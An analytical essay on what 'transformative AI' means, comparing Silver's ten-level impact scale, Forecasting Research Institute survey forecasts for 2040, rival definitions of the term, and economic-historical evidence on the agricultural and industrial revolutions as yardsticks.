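Silver's scale, like the earthquake scale, is logarithmic. Each level is ten times as powerful as the one below and about ten times as rare. His lowest level is a half-formed thought in the shower. Level 2 is an idea that someone uses but that never spreads, such as a slightly better way to brine a chicken. At level 3 somebody patents the idea or builds a prototype, and at level 4 somebody pays for it. The levels that matter for AI are higher. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and other forecasters, later used levels 5 to 10 in a question about AI, with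 slightly different examples.

| Level | Silver's description | Silver's examples | Examples in the Institute's question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Important in its category | Cool Ranch Doritos, a leading brand of windscreen wipers | A leading brand of windscreen wipers |
| 6 | On the short list for technology of the year | Post-it notes, the VCR | The VCR |
| 7 | A leading invention of the decade | Credit cards, social media | Credit cards, social media |
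| 8 | A candidate for technology of the century | Cars, electricity, the internet | Electricity, cars |
| 9 | Among the most important inventions of all time | Fire, the wheel, agriculture, the printing press, nuclear weapons | Agriculture, the wheel, the Industrial Revolution |
| 10 | Begins a new epoch for the planet | AI taking over humanity's dominant position | The rise of humans |

Numbers have the advantage of not giving an everyday word a new meaning. A sceptic can say "about an 8" to an opponent who thinks "at least a 9". Mowshowitz values the scale partly for this reason. He thinks many people who argue that "transformational" AI will turn out well actually expect something around level 8, which he doesn't consider transformational, and he wishes they would say so. He finds it hard to imagine AI reaching level 9 without soon reaching level 10.

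Seismologists measure earthquakes with instruments, and one step on their scale means ten times the ground motion and about 32 times the energy. Nobody has a unit for the impact of a technology, so the tenfold steps are figurative and people have to place each invention by judgment. Mowshowitz objects that Silver rates the blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrencies, above the microwave oven. When he polled his readers on such pairs, the blockchain lost badly to inventions from level 6. Electricity easily beat both the internet and cars, although Silver puts all three at level 8. They could still belong on the same level, since one level covers nearly a tenfold range.

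The two schemes can rank the same invention very differently, as they do with nuclear weapons. Silver puts them at level 9, above electricity. He concedes that their effect on daily life may not be obvious, but he is considering the expected value of what they might do, and they were the first invention that could have destroyed humanity. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone put them below electricity because they count how many parts of life an invention has changed.

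Level 10 is hard to define because Silver bases it on the Holocene, the geological epoch of roughly the last 12,000 years. He associates its beginning with humans becoming the dominant species and starting to reshape the Earth with technology, and explicitly not with the origin of our species. But farming began at about the same time and was one of the main ways people reshaped the Earth. The agricultural revolution could therefore count both as a 9 in its own right and, as the start of human dominance, as part of a 10. Second Thoughts' *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* dates level 10 much earlier. It treats the emergence of humans as the only previous 10, and ranks agriculture, the industrial revolution and the atomic bomb below it.

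### What forecasters expect by 2040

The Institute regularly surveys the 339 experts on its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, who include computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). It also surveys members of the public and "superforecasters", people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting competitions. Open Philanthropy, which gave "transformative" its special meaning, helped to pay for the work, although the survey used a different scale.

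In mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked each person for the probability that AI's net impact on human society would be at each level from 5 to 10 by the end of 2040. It asked again between 20 April and 11 May 2026, and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The means in the table come from people who answered both times.

| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
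|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of level 8, 2026 | 35% | 34% | not given |
| Chance of level 9, 2026 | 24% | 23% | not given |
| Chance of level 10, 2026 | 11% | 8.5% | not given |
| Mean level, 2025 | 7.86 | 7.50 | 7.18 |
| Mean level, 2026 | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |

Experts consider level 8 the most likely, at 35%. They also give 35% to levels 9 and 10 combined, and the remaining 30% to level 7 or below. The public expects lower levels. In 2025, it gave a 43% chance to level 8 or above and a 22% chance to level 9 or above, compared with the experts' 63% and 32%.

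Forecasts rose over the nine months, though not by much for most participants. About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% moved up and 11% moved down by more than one level. Much of the movement among experts was towards the middle of the range, and the share of experts who considered level 8 the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters changed more, with level 8 replacing level 7 as their most common choice.

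The mean level is a poor summary of a logarithmic scale. If one takes Silver's tenfold steps literally and gives level 8 an impact of 1, then level 9 has an impact of 10 and level 10 an impact of 100. The experts' expected impact in 2026 is then:

0.35 × 1 + 0.24 × 10 + 0.11 × 100 ≈ 13.8

Levels 5 to 7 add almost nothing to the expected impact. The total of 13.8 corresponds to a level of about 9.1, while the mean level was about 8.1. Four-fifths of the total comes from the 11% chance of level 10. If the experts moved six percentage points from level 10 to level 8, the mean level would fall by only 0.12, but the expected impact would fall by almost half. A funder who reasons as Karnofsky did would therefore learn much more from changes in the experts' 11% estimate for level 10 than from the rise in the mean level.

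The figure of 13.8 is not reliable in itself because the impacts have no unit. The Institute says it will not resolve the question because the question is "inherently subjective", and it does not plan to score the forecasts. It offered prizes for thoughtful explanations instead. The rise since 2025 is therefore evidence of what the forecasters believe, but no later event will show which of them were right.

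The phrase "net impact" adds another uncertainty. A respondent who expects AI to do enormous good and enormous harm might subtract one from the other and choose a low level, while another might choose level 10 because everything had changed. The 2040 cutoff also matters, since agriculture's impact built up over thousands of years. Someone who expects AI eventually to match the industrial revolution, but to have had only a small part of that impact by 2040, could reasonably choose level 8.

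### The printing press and level 9

The experts gave a figure of 35% for levels 9 and 10. Whether this is an estimate of transformative change in Karnofsky's sense depends on what they took level 9 to mean, and the Institute has described that level in different ways. Its 2025 announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, gave the printing press and the Industrial Revolution as examples, as did the summary of Murphy and colleagues' paper. The question printed in the paper's appendix lists agriculture, the wheel and the Industrial Revolution, but not the printing press. Silver's book includes the printing press among its examples of level 9, but not the Industrial Revolution.

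The printing press is a much smaller benchmark, at least by income. De Long's figures show no rise in income after printing reached Europe comparable to the one after 1800. A reader who saw only the 2025 summary could think AI would reach level 9 by matching the press.

The comparison between the two surveys is more reliable. The Forecasting Research Institute says it repeated the same question, so the change from 7.86 to 8.06 should not come from a change in the examples. But its summaries did change, and in 2026 it described level 9 with agriculture alone. Anyone comparing the published accounts would see 32% for something like the printing press or the Industrial Revolution, then 35% for something like agriculture, and might wrongly infer that experts had become confident of a larger kind of change.

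The Institute had similar trouble with another survey question, which asked what share of panellists would later choose each of three scenarios for AI progress. Its first summary presented the predicted shares as probabilities, and the Institute corrected the wording after readers objected. That error does not affect the question about Silver's scale, which did ask for probabilities.

Level 9 is not equivalent to transformative change even in the question's exact wording, which includes the wheel. Few people think the wheel changed civilisation as much as farming or industry did, so some of the 24% for level 9 may cover changes that Karnofsky would have left out. The 2040 deadline could instead make the 35% too low, because Open Philanthropy also counted changes that were nearly inevitable but had not yet happened.

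## How ordinary usage changes what readers understand

The people who answered the Institute's question had examples printed beside each level. Someone who comes across "transformative AI" in a grant announcement has only the everyday meaning of the word or, at best, a one-sentence definition. Muehlhauser conceded in 2017 that most people use the word for much smaller changes. He was referring only to the word itself, and one might expect a reader who has seen the definition to understand the intended meaning.

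Two years later, Muehlhauser wrote that, in Open Philanthropy's experience, most people who encounter Karnofsky's definition misunderstand it, except those who already know the organisation's work. He called the mistake understandable. The readers who misunderstood had seen the comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions and still pictured something much smaller. A different adjective would solve only part of the problem, because the comparison Karnofsky chose to specify the size of the change also seems to fail.

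### The fourth industrial revolution

Muehlhauser suspected that constant talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" was part of the cause. The phrase sounds like Karnofsky's definition, but in Muehlhauser's experience people usually use it to mean a far smaller change.

Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum, was promoting the phrase in January 2016, four months before Karnofsky published his definition. Schwab (2016), in *The 4th Industrial Revolution*, promised a transformation "unlike anything humankind has experienced before". By the summer the Forum had combined both ideas in the theme of its meeting in China, which *An interview with Professor Klaus Schwab on the theme of our meeting* (World Economic Forum, 2016) gives as "The Fourth Industrial Revolution and Its Transformational Impact". A business reader could easily have seen this version before Karnofsky's.

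Taken literally, Schwab's claim is larger than Karnofsky's minimum, since it puts the coming change beyond both earlier revolutions. But the word "fourth" shrinks the comparison, because it implies a second and a third industrial revolution. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, an article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, gives the usual list: steam power from the late eighteenth century, electricity from the late nineteenth, and information and communications technology from the late twentieth. Karnofsky and Muehlhauser's single industrial revolution includes the growth that followed, so electricity and computers are part of it. The numbered list divides that one change into three smaller ones.

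Numbering industrial revolutions also makes such events seem far more common. On Kishtainy's list, a new one has begun about once a century, whereas Karnofsky counted two transitions in roughly 10,000 years. If such events arrived at random at those rates, the chance of one beginning in any given twenty years would be nearly 20% on the first count and about 0.4% on the second. Neither figure is a serious forecast, because change has sped up over history. But Karnofsky's forecast of at least 10% within twenty years could sound cautious to a reader who expects a revolution every century, even though it is about 25 times the historical rate on his own count.

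*The Myth of the Fourth Industrial Revolution* denies that a fourth industrial revolution exists. It derives five tests from the history of the first. These tests require changes in work and community life as well as in technology, and the paper concludes that the second and third revolutions pass them. A reader persuaded by this would stop expecting a fourth revolution but would still think of industrial revolutions as a series.

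The term "agricultural revolution" in Karnofsky's comparison might also mislead people. Historians also use it for the improvements in British farming in the centuries around industrialisation, such as new crop rotations. A reader who remembers that meaning from school would think of those improvements instead of the move from foraging to farming. This is a guess about readers, and Muehlhauser does not mention it.

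### Comparing AI with a revolution or with a technology

Several recent writers liken AI to the Industrial Revolution and then describe a general purpose technology. Kishtainy says AI may prove as transformative as steam, electricity or information technology, which he treats as one class. He expects its full effect to come only after businesses reorganise, and points out that the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found hardly any gains from steam until after 1830. He also doubts that machines will take over work in general, because so much of it is physical, such as cutting hair or soothing crying toddlers. This use of the comparison is reasonable, but a reader who learned the phrase "a new industrial revolution" from it would probably take Karnofsky's definition to mean something like the spread of computers.

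In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) uses "transformation" for a change that governments can manage with familiar policies and "transformative rupture" for one that they could not manage at all. He compares AI with nuclear technology for its risks, with the Industrial Revolution for the "transformation" it brings, and with earlier computing for its continuity. Under "transformation" he calls AI a general purpose technology and expects it to automate tasks within jobs and create new industries, with enough disruption to justify retraining and wage insurance. He uses "transformative rupture" for a rival view, in which AI systems improve themselves until people can no longer control them.

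The Industrial Revolution was the change that steam engines and many other things caused. If a writer treats the revolution itself as a technology, every other general purpose technology starts to look comparable to it. *AI and the Economy* (2026) reports that economists often classify "transformative innovations" as general purpose technologies, and its examples include computers and the internet.

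*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) expects AI to be "highly transformative", partly because it is a general purpose technology like the steam engine, electricity or the printing press. However, the paper also lists features of AI that those technologies lacked, including the ability to make decisions and to speed up its own development. These features might justify a claim as large as Karnofsky's, but it is unclear from the word "highly" whether the paper is making one.

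### How specialists' definitions differ

People within the field also attach other meanings to the term. In *AI Governance*, a research agenda he wrote at Oxford, Dafoe (2018) quotes Karnofsky's definition and names Karnofsky among the people whose thinking the agenda draws on. But he chose his own, broader wording, which refers to radical changes in welfare, wealth or power.

Dafoe explains in a footnote that he deliberately chose a meaning of "transformative" between two he had seen in use, change on the scale of the two revolutions and "the mundane reorganization of industries". He reserved the phrase "revolutionary impacts" for the largest changes. He thought a broader term would let his field learn from, and contribute to, the wider discussion of AI, most of which was not about another industrial revolution. He also thought it would help researchers remember to watch for small beginnings,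 since the first domesticated plants and the first steam engines would not have looked revolutionary to most people. He admitted that, with a broader term, researchers might spread their efforts too thinly and lose sight of the most important changes.

His analogies give some idea of the range he had in mind. To show how hard it can be to recognise a transformative capability early, he cites penicillin, which took about ten years to go from discovery to a convincing demonstration, and the aeroplane. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, but the two of them built a working aeroplane two years later. Both inventions mattered enormously, but their effects were far smaller than those of the industrial revolution.

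Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone list two other definitions alongside Dafoe's and Karnofsky's. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, wrote in 2018 about AI that can go beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence. In a 2019 report on American attitudes to AI, Baobao Zhang and Dafoe used the term for AI systems "whose long-term impacts may be as profound as the industrial revolution".

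| Definition | Basis | How large the change must be | Would a superintelligence that remade civilisation count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2016 | Effects | Comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution | Yes |
| Dafoe, 2018 | Possible effects | "Radical", with no fixed minimum | Yes |
| Horowitz, 2018 | Abilities | No size given | No |
| Zhang and Dafoe, 2019 | Possible long-term effects | As profound as the industrial revolution | Yes |

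Horowitz's definition differs most from the rest. If a company built a system that could drive, translate and keep accounts, but hardly anyone bought it, the system would meet Horowitz's definition of transformative but fall far short of Karnofsky's. A superintelligence that remade civilisation would be the clearest case under Karnofsky's definition, yet Horowitz's wording excludes it.

These definitions did not simply weaken over time. A year after Dafoe chose an intermediate level, he and Zhang returned to comparing AI with the industrial revolution, although their wording, "may be", also covers AI that only has a chance of such an impact. Dafoe (2022) then applied the three nouns from his intermediate definition to the largest changes, writing that AI could transform welfare, wealth and power more than the industrial revolution did.

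Definitions of "transformative" vary at least as widely now. The economists' threshold of three to five times normal productivity growth is well below Karnofsky's comparison, while *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (September 2026) requires unaided machines to perform every economically valuable task better than people, a standard no technology has ever come close to meeting. *AI and the Economy*, from the same month, counts computers as transformative. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's three levels were meant to clear up this kind of confusion, but they help only when writers say which level they mean.

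### "Normal" and "transformative" at once

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, also call it transformative. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they write that even "transformative, general-purpose technologies" such as electricity and the internet are normal in their sense. They disagree with people who treat AI as something like a separate species, whether those people expect it to save humanity or destroy it. The first question in Narayanan's slides of the same title is how soon AI's "transformative effects" will unfold.

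Suppose a member of a parliamentary committee asks a follower of Narayanan and Kapoor and a follower of Karnofsky whether AI will be transformative, and both say yes. If the committee then asked for details, their answers might look like this.

| Question | Follower of Narayanan and Kapoor | Follower of Karnofsky |
|---|---|---|
| Which past change is the best comparison? | Electricity | The agricultural or industrial revolution |
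| How soon will it come? | Gradually, as people and institutions adapt | Possibly soon, and too soon to leave preparation until later |
| Would a big advance in AI's abilities change your forecast? | Hardly, because adoption sets the pace | Yes, because abilities largely decide when the change begins |
| When can people best influence the outcome? | When they put AI to use | While they are still developing it, as well as afterwards |
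| What should governments do first? | Make society resilient and remove obstacles to useful adoption | Prepare for extreme outcomes, even unlikely ones |

If the committee's report said only that both witnesses expected AI to be transformative, it would be accurate but leave out nearly everything the members needed to know. A minister could then cite both witnesses to justify either funding retraining or tightening the rules for AI laboratories.

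The witnesses might agree about the eventual size of the change. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say they do not know what will come after the period they describe. They compare themselves to someone at the start of the first Industrial Revolution, who could have usefully prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted computers. Their main claim is that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, so institutions can intervene at many points between invention and impact. If AI changed civilisation as much as industry did, but over a century and under laws that societies had time to write, it could be "normal" in their sense and transformative in Karnofsky's.

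"Normal" has caused as much trouble as "transformative". *From AGI to ASI* (2026) takes normal technology to mean profound impacts "no larger than the internet or smartphones", although Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity in the second sentence of their essay. In the guide, they blame the word for some of the confusion and say that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title. They kept "normal" to signal an alternative to the belief that AI is an exception to history. They also found it strange that interest in their essay grew after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025, since they had predicted slow effects even if AI's abilities kept improving fast.

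*Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the EA Forum, may show the opposite mistake. Its writer had read an interview in which Narayanan seemed to describe chief executives leaving most big decisions to AI. Narayanan compared this automation to the internet, but the writer thought even the Industrial Revolution was too small a comparison. The writer reasoned that people could turn to mental work when machines replaced muscle, but it was unclear what they would turn to next. A commenter replied that many narrow tools might advise an executive without anything close to human-level intelligence. The writer remarked that people imagine completely different things from the same descriptions of future AI.

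Some critics reject "normal" by appealing to a larger sense of "transformative". *AI is Not Normal Technology* asks whether AI might be "more transformative for what it means to be human" than any earlier technology. Its writer thinks so, and so finds it hard to call AI normal. This wording is clearer than most because it specifies what AI has to exceed. But it concerns change in what it means to be human, not in income, health or the speed of adoption, so Narayanan and Kapoor could accept the claim without giving up their own.

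### Mistakes about size, date and value

Muehlhauser describes people who read the definition and thought of a smaller change than Karnofsky meant. This mistake is easy to miss in conversation because it makes Open Philanthropy's view sound less controversial. Muehlhauser calls the forecast of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 "very contentious". But a listener who thinks the forecast is about another wave of office software may accept it, and neither the listener nor the speaker will notice that they disagree.

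A reader could also assume that AI is already transformative. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone collected examples of this usage from 2018, including a Brookings Institution report called *How Artificial Intelligence is Transforming the World* and a White House statement that AI was "quickly transforming American life and American business". In a review for the legal site Jotwell in June 2026, Paul Ohm describes chatbots, image generators and AI agents as transformative technologies. To someone used to this usage, a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 would sound like a forecast of something that happened years ago. These examples show that the everyday use exists, but none was an attempt to interpret Karnofsky's definition, so it is an inference that the everyday use leads people to misread his.

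The evidence is weakest for a mistake about value, in which readers assume that a transformative development must be good. People do often use the word as praise, as Karnofsky did when writing about philanthropy. Open Philanthropy funded work to make the outcomes of transformative AI "broadly beneficial", a qualification that would be pointless if the outcomes could only be good, but a reader who took "transformative" as praise might think the organisation wanted to bring transformative AI about. Ordinary usage is mixed, though. Ohm writes that Narayanan and Kapoor are optimistic about AI's potential for "transformative good", where "good" would be redundant if "transformative" already implied it. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* calls AI "highly transformative" and plainly expresses worry about it.

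Even the claim that people mistake the size of the change rests on reported experience. Muehlhauser does not say how many people he and his colleagues spoke to, how they found out what those people understood, or how far off those people were. Staff at a funder probably explain such a term often enough to notice a pattern. But they are also more likely to remember conversations in which the other person misunderstood, so "most people" could be an overestimate.

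A simple experiment would give better evidence. Researchers could show one group the phrase "transformative AI", a second group the phrase with Karnofsky's definition, and a third group the phrase, the definition and Muehlhauser's chart. They would then ask everyone whether AI with the impact of the internet, electricity or the whole industrial era would qualify. If the second group answered much like the first, the definition would have little effect on how readers understand the phrase. Researchers could test for the other two mistakes by also asking whether transformative AI already exists and whether it would be good.

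### Whether informed readers can manage

Technical terms often depart from common use, and people learn them. In physics, someone who holds a heavy suitcase without moving it does no work on it, however tired they get. Students find this odd at first, but they get used to it. Muehlhauser's exception for readers who knew Open Philanthropy's writing suggests that people can learn the special meaning of "transformative" too. He also describes other people's uses of the word as legitimate, so he was not asking the public to give up its own meaning. On this view, only the people who need a technical term have to understand it.

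This is a fair defence of using the word within one organisation, but the physics comparison supports "transformative" less than it first appears to. The claim about the suitcase is so strange that listeners realise "work" has a special meaning. Readers get no such warning from "AI could be transformative by 2036", which makes sense in everyday English but means something smaller. Because the two meanings of "transformative" differ mainly in degree, rather than in kind like those of "work", readers can follow a long argument without meeting a sentence that shows they have misunderstood the word.

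People also repeat claims without the definitions they depend on. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, did this in a response to their essay. They say he took their statement about the limits of human ability without the explanation of terms that came before it, which made it look foolish. Alexander might well dispute that, but if a careful critic who has read a long essay can lose track of its definitions, a journalist quoting one sentence of a forecast is much more likely to.

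Physicists also agree on what "work" means, but AI specialists do not agree on what "transformative AI" means, so a reader has to know which definition a particular writer uses. Someone who learned the term from Dafoe's agenda would understand it there, but would count too small a change as transformative when reading a call for proposals from Coefficient Giving.

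## Whether the two revolutions make a good yardstick

To interpret a forecast that uses Karnofsky's definition, a reader needs some idea of how large the agricultural and industrial revolutions were. It isn't safe to assume that the two were about the same size, or that historians know what that size was, though the definition suggests both by putting them side by side.

### How the revolutions got their names

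The word "revolution" makes the two events look like a pair, but the agricultural revolution's name was modelled on the industrial revolution's. According to *The Historiography of the Industrial Revolution*, a teaching guide, French writers in the 1820s were the first to describe an industrial revolution in Britain, which they contrasted with their own political revolution. Engels and Marx also used the phrase, and the historian Arnold Toynbee popularised it around 1880.

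In the 1930s, the Australian archaeologist V. Gordon Childe applied the same word to the beginning of farming, which he called the Neolithic Revolution. In *Man Makes Himself* (1936), he proposed judging historical changes by how far they helped people survive and multiply, because population figures could show this. Britain's population had risen steeply as it industrialised, and he thought the first farmers had multiplied in a similar way. Childe's common measure for the two revolutions was therefore population, which is not what Muehlhauser, Cotra or Davidson measured. Karnofsky's definition also leaves out a third revolution that Childe named, the urban revolution, in which farming villages grew into cities with writing and specialised trades.

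Some historians also dislike the name "Industrial Revolution". The economic historian Rondo Cameron called it a misnomer in the title of a 1982 article. Katigbak reports in *Snatched the lightning from the sky and the scepter from tyrants* that Cameron thought the name "grossly misleading", partly because people improved machinery slowly and continuously. This is mainly a complaint about speed, and a slow change can still be very large. The name is also much older than national income statistics, so low growth figures alone can't show that it was wrong. But a definition that uses the Industrial Revolution as a unit of size requires dates for its beginning and end, which are hard to settle for a long, continuous process.

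### More people in worse health

The agricultural revolution, which Muehlhauser left off his charts for lack of data, was extremely slow. People in the Near East began to farm in the tenth millennium BCE, but farmers did not reach the British Isles until about 4000 BCE. For more than five thousand years, the revolution had happened in only some places.

Most of the evidence about early farmers' health comes from skeletons. Hunger or illness in childhood can stunt growth and leave defects in tooth enamel, and anaemia and long infections can mark the bones. *The Worst Mistake in the History of the Human Race*, a 1987 essay by the scientist and popular writer Jared Diamond, describes such findings. Skeletons from Greece and Turkey suggest that men averaged about 5 feet 9 inches near the end of the last ice age but only 5 feet 3 inches by 3000 BCE. At Dickson Mounds in Illinois, archaeologists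 compared people who lived before and after the shift to intensive maize farming. The farmers had nearly 50% more enamel defects, four times as much anaemia and three times as many bone lesions from infection. Their estimated life expectancy at birth was 19 years, down from 26.

Diamond blamed a narrower diet, reliance on a few crops that could fail, and crowding. In *Against the Grain* (2017), the political scientist James C. Scott put more weight on crowding, because villages brought people, livestock and stored grain together, which gave infections many more hosts. He also argued that grain made farmers easy to tax, because it ripens above ground at a predictable time. If so, farming may have reduced many people's freedom as well as their health.

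Skeletons can be misleading, however. In 1992 the anthropologist James Wood and colleagues pointed out that bone lesions take time to form, so someone who dies quickly of an infection leaves a skeleton without them. More lesions could therefore mean that more people survived long enough to develop them. The average age at death can also fall without anyone's chance of survival changing. If families have more babies and many babies die, as they did in every early society, a cemetery will contain more young children. Neither effect explains the loss of height as easily, although the arrival of people with different ancestry can also change average height.

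After farming began, the proportion of young people among the dead rose in many regions and the remains of settlements became denser, which is evidence that more children were born and populations grew. Foragers who moved camp had to carry any child too young to keep up, so they tended to space births about four years apart, whereas a settled mother could have a child every two years or so. Deaths later rose too, and local populations levelled off after about a thousand years on average.

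World population grew much more slowly at first. Scott gives estimates of about 4 million people in 10,000 BCE and 5 million in 5000 BCE, followed by a twentyfold increase over the next five thousand years. At those rates, population would have doubled about every 15,500 years in the first period and every 1,200 years in the second. These estimates are hardly better than guesses, but if they are roughly right, most of the acceleration came thousands of years after the first farms.

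Farming therefore led to many more people, who for a long time were probably shorter and sicker. It brought one of the largest changes in growth ever, since Hanson's farming economy grew about 250 times as fast as his hunting economy, but it may have been a change for the worse for the average person's health. Someone who cares about total well-being could still count it as a gain, because far more people were alive to enjoy whatever was good in their lives. Muehlhauser's measures, such as life expectancy and income per person, are mostly averages, so they don't count the larger population as a gain.

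### British growth, revised downwards

The statistics for industrial Britain are much better, but economic historians have revised them. Estimates from the early 1980s had output growing by 2.7% a year between 1801 and 1830, and total factor productivity by 1.3%. *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2019) gives newer estimates of 1.6% and 0.19%. The older figures overstated output growth because they relied on a study that had adjusted money incomes with an unsuitable price index. A later review of the research, *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution* (Crafts, 2021), again found a gradual acceleration and no sudden "take-off".

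Growth was slow because the famous inventions affected only a small part of the economy. Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making employed 13.4% of workers. Steam engines burned so much coal that water power stayed cheaper for most users for decades. *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2002) cites an estimate that Britain's national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1% lower if James Watt had never improved the steam engine. Steam had its greatest effect on British productivity in the third quarter of the nineteenth century, nearly a hundred years after Watt's patent.

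Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson argued in 1992 against relying on national averages, which they said miss innovation in small firms and poorly recorded trades, and hide the growing use of women's and children's labour and the specialisation of whole regions. These changes are good reasons to call the period revolutionary, and their omission may also mean that the growth estimates are somewhat low. But anyone who defines transformative change by growth has to use growth figures, despite what they leave out.

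### Wages and welfare

Ordinary people gained little from the Industrial Revolution at first. The economic historian Robert Allen coined the phrase "Engels' pause" for the early decades of the nineteenth century, when, on his account, wages lagged behind output and owners of capital took a growing share of national income. By one widely quoted estimate, output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%.

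Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, disputes much of this. He puts the rise in output per worker at about 38% and thinks Allen used the wrong prices to calculate labour's share. A mill worker made cloth, which was getting cheaper, but had to buy food and shelter. Wages lagged behind productivity when adjusted for the prices of what workers bought, but had nearly caught up by 1830 when adjusted for the prices of what Britain produced. By the second measure, labour's share of national income hardly changed, and profits grew mainly at the expense of landowners' rents.

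The dispute is about who received the gains and has less bearing on how large they were. Using Allen's wage series, Crafts finds that the average worker could buy only about 14% more in 1830 than in 1770. Other series show larger increases, including one in which wages rise by 46.5% between 1780 and 1840. Some workers were ruined whichever series is right. Handloom weavers' earnings fell from 276 pence a week in 1805 to 75 pence by 1830, after the power loom arrived.

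Wages also leave out much of what changed in people's lives. *Industrialization, health and human welfare* (Gallardo Albarrán, 2022) describes an index for England that combines income, life expectancy, working time and inequality. Between 1760 and 1800, life expectancy rose by five years, but real wages fell, hours lengthened and inequality grew, so welfare declined by about 0.3% a year. From 1800 to 1850, welfare rose by about 0.7% a year, mainly because of higher wages. Compounded, these rates give a fall of 11% by 1800 and a gain of about 26% over the ninety years. If welfare rose steadily after 1800, the average English person was worse off than in 1760 until about 1817. GDP per person shows a larger overall gain and no early decline.

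The wage figures can be read more favourably in light of population growth, which rose from about 0.36% a year before 1770 to 1.13% a year over the next fifty years. Crafts estimates that, under the conditions of earlier centuries, this growth would have cut real wages by about 25% by 1820. Instead they rose by nearly 12%, leaving them about 50% higher than they would have been. A chart of living standards cannot show this difference, because the fall in wages never happened. The population growth also suggests a similarity between the two revolutions, since in both cases much of the early gain went into supporting more people.

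### Would the revolution have qualified?

The growth thresholds for transformative AI get much of their appeal from the comparison with the industrial revolution. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), for example, introduces the term by saying that AI's impact could be comparable to that of the two revolutions, then gives Brynjolfsson and colleagues' threshold, productivity growth of three to five times the historical average. A reader would naturally assume that the industrial revolution itself met this threshold.

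The table applies the test to the newer estimates from Crafts, taking 1700–1760 as the historical average.

| Period | Output growth per year | Productivity growth per year | Productivity growth compared with 1700–1760 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–1760 | 0.67% | 0.15% | – |
| 1760–1780 | 0.85% | 0.05% | 0.3 times |
| 1780–1800 | 1.48% | 0.27% | 1.8 times |
| 1800–1830 | 1.62% | 0.19% | 1.3 times |
| 1830–1856 | 2.36% | 0.46% | 3.1 times |
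| 1856–1873 | 2.38% | 1.34% | 8.9 times |
| 1873–1913 | 1.86% | 0.68% | 4.5 times |

Britain's growth fell far short of Davidson's threshold of 30% output growth. It never averaged more than 2.4% in any of these periods, and reached only 3.4% in the boom after the Second World War. Davidson's figure was chosen for an economy already growing at 3%, so it may be unfair to apply it here, and Cotra's tenfold acceleration is a better test. Britain fails that test too, because ten times its early rate would be 6.7% a year, and the fastest period before 1914 reached only 3.6 times the early rate. Cotra got her factor of ten from world figures, which start from much slower growth. Britain, the first country to industrialise, was already growing fairly fast before its industrial revolution, so its growth accelerated by a smaller factor than the world's.

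The productivity threshold is a closer call. Britain would not have met it between 1760 and 1830, the usual dates of the revolution. It would have just met the lower end from 1830 to 1856 and passed easily after that. But this result depends on whether the figures are adjusted for the quality of labour, which rises when, for example, workers are better educated. With that adjustment, productivity growth in 1830–1856 was only 2.7 times the early rate, and in 1873–1913 it fell below the early rate, so the acceleration would hardly count as sustained.

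The older statistics lead to the opposite conclusion. They show productivity growing by 0.2% a year in 1761–1800 and 1.3% a year in 1801–1830, which is 6.5 times as fast. An economist applying the threshold in 1982 would have concluded that the industrial revolution was transformative while it was happening, but an economist applying it now would not.

One could also read the threshold as a fixed rate of 3% to 5%, based on a modern average of 1%. British productivity did not grow that fast in any period Crafts covers. It grew fastest between 1950 and 1973, at 2.4% a year.

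The thresholds can still define very fast growth. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) points out that earlier technologies allowed income per person in rich countries to keep growing by about 2% a year but did not noticeably speed up that growth. The paper treats this as a reason to doubt that any given new technology will cause explosive growth, but argues that AI able to match people at most or all economic tasks would be an exception. Such a change would have no precedent, so calling it "another industrial revolution" makes it sound more familiar than it is.

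### Which industrial revolution

When Muehlhauser mentions the industrial revolution, he asks in brackets, "what collection of events is that?" The term can mean only the changes in Britain up to about 1830, or it can also include all the growth that followed.

The newer estimates imply that British output per hour of work rose by about 19% between 1760 and 1830. From 1830 to 2016 it rose about fifteenfold, even excluding 1913–1924 and 1937–1950, which the estimates don't cover. On a logarithmic scale, which gives the early period more weight, only about 6% of the total rise came before 1830. A modern economy with productivity growth of 2% a year would match the gain of the narrow industrial revolution in about nine years.

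Anyone who uses the Industrial Revolution as an example of a very large change must therefore mean the broad version. There is a reasonable case for crediting the early inventors with what came later. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, says the essence of the revolution was the "invention of a new method of invention", which sped up technical progress in the long run. On this view, the most important change came early, before most of its benefits.

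But the broad version has no obvious end. British output per hour almost tripled between 1830 and 1913 and has kept growing since, so a person who spoke in 1913 of "a change as large as the industrial revolution" would have meant something much smaller than a person who says it today. Muehlhauser dealt with the missing end date by stopping his charts at 2000.

Agriculture raises the same problem in a more extreme form. If the agricultural revolution includes everything farming made possible, it includes cities, writing and the industrial revolution, so it must be at least as large as the industrial revolution. If it includes only the first few thousand years of farming, it may have made the average person worse off.

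### A rough comparison without a unit

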